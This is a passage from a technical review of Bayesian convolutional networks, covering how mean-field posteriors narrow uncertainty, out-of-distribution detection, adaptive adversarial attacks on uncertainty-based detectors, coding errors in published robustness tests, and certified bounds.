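Even after full training, a mean-field posterior can be narrower than the exact one. For example, if two pixels always have the same value in the training images, the labels constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference. If each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.14 in the exact posterior. A mean-field posterior treats the weights as independent, so it cannot keep the difference wide and the sum narrow, and it narrows both weights. If the curvature of the loss along the sum is 10,000, each weight's standard deviation falls to about 0.01, and that of the difference falls to 0.014. When a new image gives the two pixels different values, samples from the mean-field posterior disagree about a tenth as much as samples from the exact posterior would.

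In a convolutional network, a black corner alone does not necessarily leave any filter weight unconstrained, because each filter also passes over the rest of the image. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so some combinations of values within a small patch hardly ever occur. Izmailov and colleagues found that the components of first-layer filters along these rare combinations followed the prior when sampled by HMC, but were close to zero after ordinary training.

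Pixel noise produces many such combinations, whereas shifting or rotating an image produces few. This fits the results for a small CNN, which was most competitive on shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated digits and performed poorly on noisy ones. A version with a heavier-tailed prior did no better than guessing on foggy or brightened images, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

Very small training sets also leave many combinations unconstrained. With 50 training digits, a fully connected network sampled by HMC was 53.4% accurate, while an ordinary network was 66.4% accurate. With 1,000 digits, the two were equally accurate. The advantage that Raina and Schmah found for variational networks on 500 digits therefore may not hold for the exact posterior.

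To improve accuracy, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior called EmpCov, which gives first-layer weights a small variance along combinations of pixel values that rarely vary in the training images. EmpCov helped a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, especially on noisy images, but by itself made little difference for one trained on MNIST. The researchers measured accuracy and calibration, not detection. Because EmpCov suppresses the scatter, it could also make noisy or otherwise unusual images harder to detect.

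### Disagreement in larger networks

Epistemic uncertainty may also shrink as models grow. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows this for ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. If the probability that a single network assigns to a class varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over ten networks varies with a standard deviation of about 0.095. The mutual information computed across several such averages is therefore roughly ten times lower.

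The paper proposes that a wide network behaves like an implicit ensemble of smaller ones, and it reports similar patterns in fully connected networks of different widths trained on MNIST. The collapse of explicit ensembles also occurs with random forests, so it is not specific to neural networks.

However, a very wide network can still be uncertain under the exact posterior. The Gaussian processes above are infinitely wide networks, and they remain uncertain away from their data. Their output is a sum over $H$ hidden units with weights of size about $1/\sqrt{H}$, so its variance stays the same as $H$ grows, whereas the variance of an average, with weights of $1/H$, would shrink. It is unclear whether a large CNN trained by variational inference behaves more like the sum or the average. As with tempering, a uniform fall in mutual information would only require a new threshold, but a larger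 fall on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones would lower the AUROC.

### How to find the cause

When a Bayesian CNN's mutual information is low on images it should flag, the quickest check is the histogram of weight spreads described earlier. If the spreads have barely changed during training, longer training or wider initial spreads are worth trying before concluding that the mean-field approximation or the exact posterior is the cause.

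The next step is to retrain with a narrower and a wider prior, and compare the disagreement on familiar images and on OOD images set aside for tuning. Comparing accuracy isn't enough, because D'Angelo and Henning fitted the same one-dimensional data with two weight priors, and both fitted well but had very different uncertainty away from the data. The effect of a prior also depends on the width of the layers. Foong and colleagues calculate that if every weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, the output of a network with four hidden layers of 50 units has a prior standard deviation of about 1,000. Dividing the prior variance of each layer's weights by the number of inputs to that layer prevents this.

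If changing the prior does not help, the user can run HMC on a small network with the same prior, the same data and no tempering. For a small CNN on MNIST, Izmailov and colleagues needed about three hours on an eight-core machine-learning accelerator to run 100 iterations. If the HMC samples disagree about the missed images and the variational samples do not, the variational approximation is causing the low uncertainty. If the HMC samples also agree with one another, a more flexible approximate posterior is unlikely to help. The result may not hold for a much larger network, but this tests the approximation more directly than comparing accuracies does.

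The user can also search for inputs with low uncertainty instead of testing only on chosen OOD datasets. D'Angelo and Henning propose this because no collection of datasets can cover every unfamiliar input. For two-dimensional inputs, they drew random points and were more likely to keep those with low uncertainty. For a CNN, random images would almost never be useful, so it is more practical to start from noise or an unfamiliar photograph and change the pixels step by step to lower the mutual information while keeping the predictive entropy low. If the resulting images do not resemble the training data, the detector has blind spots, although the search does not show how often such images will occur in use.

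### Controlling uncertainty away from the data

The usual training loss only rewards good predictions on training images and leaves those on unfamiliar images to the prior and the architecture. Function-space variational inference tries to control them directly. It replaces the divergence between weight distributions with a divergence between distributions of the network's outputs, in practice at a chosen set of inputs $X_R$:

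$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid f)] - \mathrm{KL}[q(f(X_R))\,\|\,p(f(X_R))]$$

The prior $p(f)$ could be a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, which is uncertain away from the data. Training would then penalize a network for making confident predictions at inputs in $X_R$ without support from the training labels.

Choosing $X_R$ is difficult. D'Angelo and Henning point out that this method, like others that build a prior over functions into a network, enforces the prior only on a specified set of inputs, and a realistic set of images is hard to cover. Farquhar and colleagues add that variational inference on functions becomes intractable when the inputs have many dimensions. Neither paper tests whether the method improves detection by a CNN, so the argument for it is stronger than the evidence they offer.

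The evidence for training with outliers is stronger, at least for ordinary networks in the CIFAR tests of *OpenOOD v1.5* described earlier. Like choosing $X_R$, training with outliers requires the user to guess what unfamiliar images will look like.

Training a Bayesian CNN on outliers also affects which uncertainty score works. If every weight sample learns to assign equal probability to all classes on outliers, predictive entropy is high but mutual information is zero. A detector trained this way should therefore use predictive entropy. It should also be tested on unfamiliar images that differ from the training outliers.

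## Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a network handle it wrongly. Researchers usually limit the size of the alteration. For CIFAR-10, a common limit is a change of 8 on the 0–255 scale for each colour value, which is hard to see. Adversarial inputs are a harder test than a fixed OOD dataset because the attacker searches for images on which the detector fails.

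### What the attacker wants and knows

An attacker may alter an in-distribution image, such as a photograph of a truck, so that the network labels it a frog and the detector doesn't flag it. An attacker may also alter an OOD image, such as a photograph of a house number, until the network's uncertainty falls below the detector's threshold. The second attack succeeds whichever label the network gives.

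*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defines three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with zero knowledge attacks the classifier and is unaware of the detector. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the detector's type and training method, but not its parameters or exact training data. An attacker with perfect knowledge also knows the parameters. For a Bayesian network, this includes knowing the approximate posterior, so the attacker can draw weight samples but can't predict which ones the detector will draw.

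In an adaptive attack, the attacker accounts for the detector. Against a Bayesian detector, the attacker must change the prediction averaged over weight samples while keeping the uncertainty score low. A detector that withstands only attacks on the classifier may fail against an attacker who knows about it.

### How all the weight samples can be fooled at once

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Suppose moving any one of them across its full range would change the correct class's lead over another class by 0.1. If every value moves by 8/255 of its range in the harmful direction, the lead falls by $3{,}072 \times 0.031 \times 0.1 \approx 9.6$. If every value moves by the same amount in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the lead changes by only about 0.17.

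Suppose these sensitivities differ between weight samples, independently for each colour value, with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is as large as the sensitivities themselves. The fall in the lead still varies by only about 0.17 between samples. A lead of 5 becomes roughly −4.6 in every sample, so all the samples give the wrong class a probability of about 99%, and mutual information is close to zero.

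Real networks are nonlinear, unlike this one, but the example shows that networks with randomly sampled weights can still agree about an adversarial image. The samples would disagree more if their sensitivities to many pixels varied together, or if the average sensitivity were close to zero.

### Early evidence for detection

The argument for Bayesian detectors is that adversarial images lie away from the training data, where uncertainty should be higher. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, using convolutional networks with Monte Carlo dropout. They combined dropout uncertainty with a density estimate based on the last hidden layer, and in some cases reached an AUROC of 90% or more. Their negative examples included noisy images as well as normal ones, so the detector had to distinguish adversarial images from noisy ones.

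Their uncertainty score adds up the variances of the class probabilities across dropout passes. Like mutual information, it is zero when all passes agree.

Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, found that uncertainty could separate adversarial images from test images. An ordinary network was overconfident on the adversarial images, whereas the predictive entropy of dropout networks rose on them. They used ten forward passes per image and called the results initial.

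Smith and Gal (2018) tested which kind of uncertainty responds to adversarial inputs. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) describes how Smith and Gal ran a ResNet-50 with dropout on clean, noisy and adversarial photographs of cats and dogs. They concluded that epistemic uncertainty in particular, which mutual information measures, may help to detect the adversarial photographs.

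### Gradients that cancel

Many attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to decide how to change an image. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, proved that this gradient, averaged over the posterior, is zero at almost every natural image under certain conditions. The argument has three steps:

1. With unlimited data and a large enough network, every network in the posterior has zero loss on the data manifold, the set of images that the source can produce. The loss is therefore constant along the manifold, and any gradient must point away from it.
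2. For each such network, there is another that makes the same predictions on the manifold but has the opposite gradient.
3. Both networks fit the data equally well, and an uninformative prior makes them equally likely, so their gradients cancel.

The permanently black pixel in the previous section is a simple case. Its weight is equally likely to be $w$ or $-w$, so brightening it slightly has no effect on average.

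The theorem assumes a fully trained network, the exact posterior, a uniform or very wide prior, and an almost everywhere smooth manifold. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that networks never reach the limit in practice and that they cannot rigorously measure how close a network is to it. They expected variational inference to give some protection but did not guarantee it.

Even where the theorem holds, a zero gradient at one image does not limit the effect of a larger change. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 in every weight sample, and turning a black pixel white adds 10 to the lead in half the samples and subtracts 10 in the others. The average gradient at the original image is zero, but the change lowers the averaged probability of the correct class from 95% to 50%. The samples then disagree almost completely, as they do with the white frame around a digit, so the change would be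 detectable from the mutual information even though it ruins the prediction.

Carbone and colleagues tested the theory on 500 images from each of two datasets, with pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used one-step and iterative gradient attacks, with 250 weight samples per image. The variational network had three hidden layers of 512 neurons, which suggests it was fully connected. Its accuracy was about 95% on clean MNIST digits, and 93.6% and 93.8% under the two attacks.

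The results for the network sampled by HMC are more suspicious. The network was about 95% accurate on clean digits and 96% to 97% accurate under the gradient attacks, but only 85% accurate when the pixel changes had random signs. The gradient attacks therefore failed to produce harmful changes that were easy to produce by chance. Carbone and colleagues attribute this to cancelling gradients, but errors in computing the gradients would have the same effect.

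In a comparison of more than 1,000 network designs, the more accurate Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) networks were also more robust. Among the variational networks, higher accuracy seemed to go with lower robustness, as it did for ordinary networks.

### Dropout uncertainty against an adaptive attack

Carlini and Wagner tested ten published detectors, including Feinman and colleagues' dropout score, on convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They computed the score from 30 dropout passes per image. It detected 96% of the adversarial MNIST images produced by two weak attacks, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. For a stronger attack that was also not designed to evade the detector, it detected 75% of adversarial MNIST images and 95% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images.

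The detector still caught 60% of the images from the first adaptive attack. A revised attack, designed to produce images that get the same wrong label under many different dropout patterns, evaded the detector 98% of the time. Testing only the first attack would have made the detector seem much safer than it was.

Dropout made the attacker's task harder. The average Euclidean distance between the original and altered digits rose from 2.05 without the detector to 3.68 with it, and the changes were becoming visible. For CIFAR-10, the distance increased about fivefold to 1.1, but the changes remained imperceptible. A distance of 1.1 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values changes each value by about 2% of its range.

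Hiding the network's parameters from the attacker gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner built adversarial digits on a network trained on different data, and 90% of them also fooled the target, rising to 98% with 15% more distortion. They still considered dropout uncertainty the only one of the ten detectors that was "not completely broken".

Feinman and colleagues' density score did worse on CIFAR-10. In 80% of cases, the adversarial image had a higher estimated density than the original.

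### Errors in the robustness tests

Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind several claims that Bayesian networks are robust, and found that all of it applied softmax twice when computing the attack. Bayesian networks usually output averaged probabilities, whereas standard attack software takes logits and applies softmax itself. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 100% into 23%, which makes predictions look more uniform and weakens the attack.

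The code of Carbone and colleagues also averaged the gradients of individual weight samples instead of computing the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Very large logits caused numerical overflow, so many gradients were exactly zero for reasons unrelated to the theorem. Feng and colleagues corrected these problems and measured accuracy under attack again on MNIST:

| Network | One-step, reported | One-step, re-tested | Iterative, reported | Iterative, re-tested |
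|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.1% |

The re-test appears to have allowed pixel changes of 0.3, three times the original limit, so larger changes may explain part of the fall. The coding errors are serious regardless, and Feng and colleagues also found no significant advantage for Bayesian networks at smaller limits in their own experiments. They do not dispute the theorem, but they reject the experiments in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), a later paper by largely the same group, on the same grounds.

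Two other errors affected Smith and Gal's detection test. Batch normalisation remained in training mode, so an image's score could depend on the other images in its batch, and the clean, noisy and adversarial images were batched separately. The code also clipped the noisy images' pixel values to between 0 and 1, although their scale was 0 to 255. This removed most of the images' content and gave them very low epistemic uncertainty, which made the detector look better than it was.

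After Feng and colleagues fixed these errors, the detector did no better than rejecting inputs at random, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. A stronger attack that also targeted the uncertainty reduced accuracy to 2% and evaded the detector.

In a fourth set of experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested a regularisation method for Bayesian networks. Their code computed each attack from one randomly chosen weight sample. When the attack used the averaged prediction instead, accuracy under a one-step attack fell from 44% to 24% at the limit where they had claimed the largest benefit.

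Anyone evaluating a Bayesian detector can check whether the attack is working properly. Feng and colleagues recommend fixing the normalisation layers while leaving the random weights active, and watching for gradients that vanish during the attack. They also recommend raising the limit on pixel changes, because if accuracy stays high even when the attacker can change the image drastically, the attack is probably faulty. Evaluators can also attack a single network whose weights are drawn from the posterior and then held fixed.

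### Variational CNNs under attack

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks, including a four-layer CNN and a ResNet-18 trained by Bayes by Backprop. Their results are the most direct evidence here on variational CNNs. The other Bayesian methods were Monte Carlo dropout, function-space variational inference and, for the small CNN only, HMC. The attacker had full access to the posterior and used ten weight samples at each step, and each prediction was an average over 100 weight samples.

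With changes of up to 8/255, the ResNet-18 networks had these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Clean | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 24.0% | 4.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.1% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 94.8% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
| Function-space inference | 93.5% | 43.9% | 5.2% |

Variational inference seems to help against the one-step attack, but the advantage disappears under the iterative one.

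To test detection, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and adversarial images and rejected those with the highest predictive entropy. They measured accuracy on the remaining images at rejection rates from 0% to 99% and averaged the results. If the network labels all clean images correctly and all adversarial ones wrongly, a perfect detector raises accuracy from 50% to 100% by rejecting half of the images. The worst possible detector rejects all the clean images first, which lowers accuracy to 0%.

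Feng and colleagues give 87.5% and 12.5% as the best and worst possible averages, but they assume that accuracy changes linearly with the share $r$ of images rejected. With a perfect detector, accuracy is $0.5/(1-r)$ for $r$ up to 0.5. The correct limits are therefore about 84.7% and 15.3%, and random rejection gives an average of 50%.

The same test was repeated with OOD images, using clothing for MNIST networks and house numbers for CIFAR-10 networks. The attack lowered the networks' uncertainty about the OOD images and did not alter the in-distribution images. The table gives the average accuracies. The adaptive attack first causes a misclassification and then reduces uncertainty.

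| Training data and method | Familiar, one-step | Familiar, iterative | Familiar, adaptive | OOD, unaltered | OOD, one-step | OOD, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% | 83.9% | 61.0% | 47.2% |
| MNIST, Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 55.2% | 20.0% |
| MNIST, Bayes by Backprop | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% | 83.9% | 48.2% | 18.0% |
| MNIST, function-space | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% | 84.1% | 60.0% | 15.5% |
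| CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% | 77.5% | 75.3% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Bayes by Backprop | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% | 79.2% | 73.0% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10, function-space | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% | 80.5% | 78.2% | 15.2% |

Some values in the first column exceed 84.7% because the one-step attack left some images correctly classified.

For the CIFAR-10 networks, the iterative attack on house numbers reduced the result to the corrected minimum. Nearly every altered house number must have had lower entropy than nearly every CIFAR-10 photograph, which corresponds to an AUROC close to 0%. The one-step attack barely affected the same detectors, so testing with it alone would have been badly misleading.

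The iterative attack on familiar images also defeated the variational detectors, although it targeted only the classifier. By contrast, Carlini and Wagner measured a 95% detection rate for a CIFAR-10 attack that also targeted only the classifier. The results probably differ because their attack made the smallest change that would produce the wrong label. This leaves an image near the boundary between two classes, where predictions are uncertain. The attack used by Feng and colleagues kept increasing the loss within a fixed limit on the size of the change, so the classifier could assign the wrong label with high confidence. In the linear example, the first kind of attack would lower the lead to just below zero, while the second would lower it to −4.6.

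HMC resisted attacks better than the variational methods on MNIST, so a more accurate posterior may help. But on altered images of clothing, HMC did slightly worse than random rejection. The CNN used with HMC also had only about 100,000 parameters.

The new experiments used predictive entropy as both the score and the target of the attack, so they do not show how a detector based on mutual information would perform. The re-test of Smith and Gal, however, gives little reason to expect a large improvement. Switching to an ensemble does not solve the problem either, since Feng and colleagues cite earlier work that successfully attacked the OOD detection of deep ensembles.

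### Defences added to the network

Mitros and colleagues, whose OOD benchmark is described earlier, also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial images. They used a ten-step attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.1, about three times the usual limit if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attack reduced accuracy to below 2% for an ordinary network, Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG.

They then added three defences. Top-k keeps only the largest activations in each layer. MMLDA trains the network to gather each class's features around a fixed centre. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, or abstains if the vote is too close. The table gives the AUROC for telling adversarial images from clean ones by entropy:

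| Defence | Ordinary | Monte Carlo dropout | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 36.5% | 73.8% |
| Top-k | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| MMLDA | 53.2% | 85.7% | 70.4% |
| Randomised smoothing | 62.7% | 57.1% | 48.3% |

Without a defence, the ordinary and dropout networks' predictions were typically more certain for adversarial images than for clean ones, as in Feng and colleagues' tests. SWAG did better, but it is not a variational method.

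Mitros and colleagues do not describe the attack as targeting entropy, so these results should count as non-adaptive. The near-perfect figures for top-k are especially doubtful. When a layer keeps only its largest activations, a small change to the image can switch units on or off abruptly, which makes gradients of little use to an attack. Top-k also worked equally well for the ordinary network, so the Bayesian treatment added nothing there.

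Some of the accuracy figures are hard to interpret. With dropout and randomised smoothing, the network is listed as 88.9% accurate on adversarial images while abstaining on 18.0%. These add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy cannot be a share of all images. The 88.9% is also higher than the 87.0% listed for clean images.

The defences also affected ordinary OOD detection. With randomised smoothing, the dropout network's AUROC for CIFAR-100 fell from 89.9% to 69.3%. With MMLDA, it rose to 99.2%, and the ordinary network reached 99.9%. The MMLDA results are very high for near-OOD images, well above what outlier exposure achieved in *OpenOOD v1.5*, and they need independent confirmation.

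### Priors and more flexible posteriors

Ávila Moreno, Hortúa and Mora-Valencia (2025), in *Adversarial Image Detection Based on Bayesian Neural Layers*, tested whether a better posterior or prior makes adversarial images easier to detect. They trained variational versions of the convolutional networks VGG16 and VGG19 on images of digits and clothing. Some of the networks were Bayesian throughout and others only in the last layer. They compared the mean-field Gaussian with multiplicative normalising flows, which transform simple random variables to represent more complicated weight distributions.

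In one experiment, the distribution of a layer's outputs was recorded for normal training images. Adversarial images and normal test images were then compared by their distance from this distribution. A larger gap between the two distances should make adversarial images easier to detect. For VGG16 on digits, under the stronger of two iterative attacks, the gap at the logits was 3.86 for the fully Bayesian mean-field network but only 0.01 when just the last layer was Bayesian. With normalizing flows, the gaps were 1.69 and 0.85.

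They tested non-Gaussian priors only for VGG16 on digits, with one attack at two settings. At the first setting, the effect of a heavy-tailed Cauchy prior depended on how much of the network was Bayesian. It raised the difference from 1.35 to 2.82 when only the last layer was Bayesian. In the fully Bayesian network, it lowered the difference slightly, from 1.93 to 1.87, while a Gumbel prior raised it to 2.14.

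These distances are weak evidence about detection because they depend on the scale of the outputs. Doubling every logit would double the distance without making the two groups of images any easier to separate. Ávila Moreno and colleagues report no AUROC or false-alarm rate. They conclude that Bayesian networks outperform ordinary ones, but their tables list no ordinary networks. They adjusted the attacks for the randomness of the weights but do not describe any attack on the distance measure, so the tests do not appear to be adaptive.

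A narrower prior can make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. According to Feng and colleagues, Blaas and Roberts found in 2021 that narrow priors made a fully connected variational network more robust but kept it from fitting the data, while wide priors had the opposite effect.

### Adversarial training

Each step of adversarial training alters the training images to increase the loss, then trains the network to label the altered images correctly. Feng and colleagues describe it as the standard way to make ordinary networks robust. Several groups have combined it with variational inference by replacing the images in the ELBO's data term with adversarial ones and adding a regularisation term.

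Adversarial training of Bayesian neural networks has had modest results so far. Liu and colleagues introduced a method for it in 2018, but Zimmermann found a year later that the method's robustness fell significantly under an attack that averaged gradients over weight samples. It is also unclear whether the remaining robustness came from the Bayesian treatment of the weights or from adversarial training alone. Doan and colleagues reported in 2022 that this kind of training can make the posterior collapse onto a single solution, and proposed a different objective to prevent it. A collapsed posterior would be particularly harmful for OOD detection.

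Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness to attacks that nobody has tried. The approximate posterior also no longer approximates the posterior for the original data, because the training images keep changing. Feng and colleagues note that these studies measured accuracy and did not test uncertainty-based detection. Training a network to label altered images of trucks correctly would not obviously make it more uncertain about altered images of house numbers, so a detector would need a separate test on those.

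### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a proof that no change to a particular image within a stated limit can alter the prediction. Unlike a failed attack, it covers every change within that limit.

Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote of the network's predictions. It works with any classifier and can provide a proof that small changes to the input will not change the vote. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ and a majority share $p$ of the copies receive the same class, the vote cannot change within a Euclidean distance of $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Because $p$ is estimated from a finite number of copies, the proof uses a lower confidence limit for it.

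Mitros and colleagues used 55 copies, $s = 0.56$ and an error probability of 0.001. Even if all 55 copies received the same class, the lower limit for $p$ would be about 88%, which certifies a distance of at most 0.66. Their attack could change each of the 3,072 colour values by 0.1, a total distance of up to 5.5, so a certificate at these settings would not have covered most of the changes available to the attacker.

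For a Bayesian network, a robustness bound has to cover the weights as well as the input. One approach is to give each pixel and weight an interval and calculate the range of each layer's output. If the correct class has the highest logit throughout the final range, the prediction stays correct for every input and weight sample inside the intervals.

Such ranges are much wider than the outputs that occur in practice. To include about 97% of weight samples from the LeNet-5 in the training recipe, the interval for each of its 61,470 weights must extend five standard deviations in each direction. If the last layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.0067 and its 84 inputs are each about 1 in size, these weights alone allow each logit to move by 2.8 in either direction, although it typically varies by only 0.06. Such wide ranges make it hard to prove anything about large changes to the input,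 and Feng and colleagues note that certificates generally cover much smaller changes than the usual attacks make.

In 2021, Wicker and colleagues proposed training variational networks for certified robustness by changing the objective. Feng and colleagues object that the result no longer approximates the original posterior. They also found the same coding errors in the attack tests, which made an HMC network's accuracy on altered clothing images appear to be 40% instead of about 6%. These errors affect the measured accuracy under attack, but not certificates calculated from bounds, which don't depend on the attack code.

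A certificate for the predicted class does not establish that the class is correct, and it does not protect against disguised OOD images. Protecting against them would require proving that every image within the allowed distance of the OOD image has an uncertainty score above the detector's threshold.
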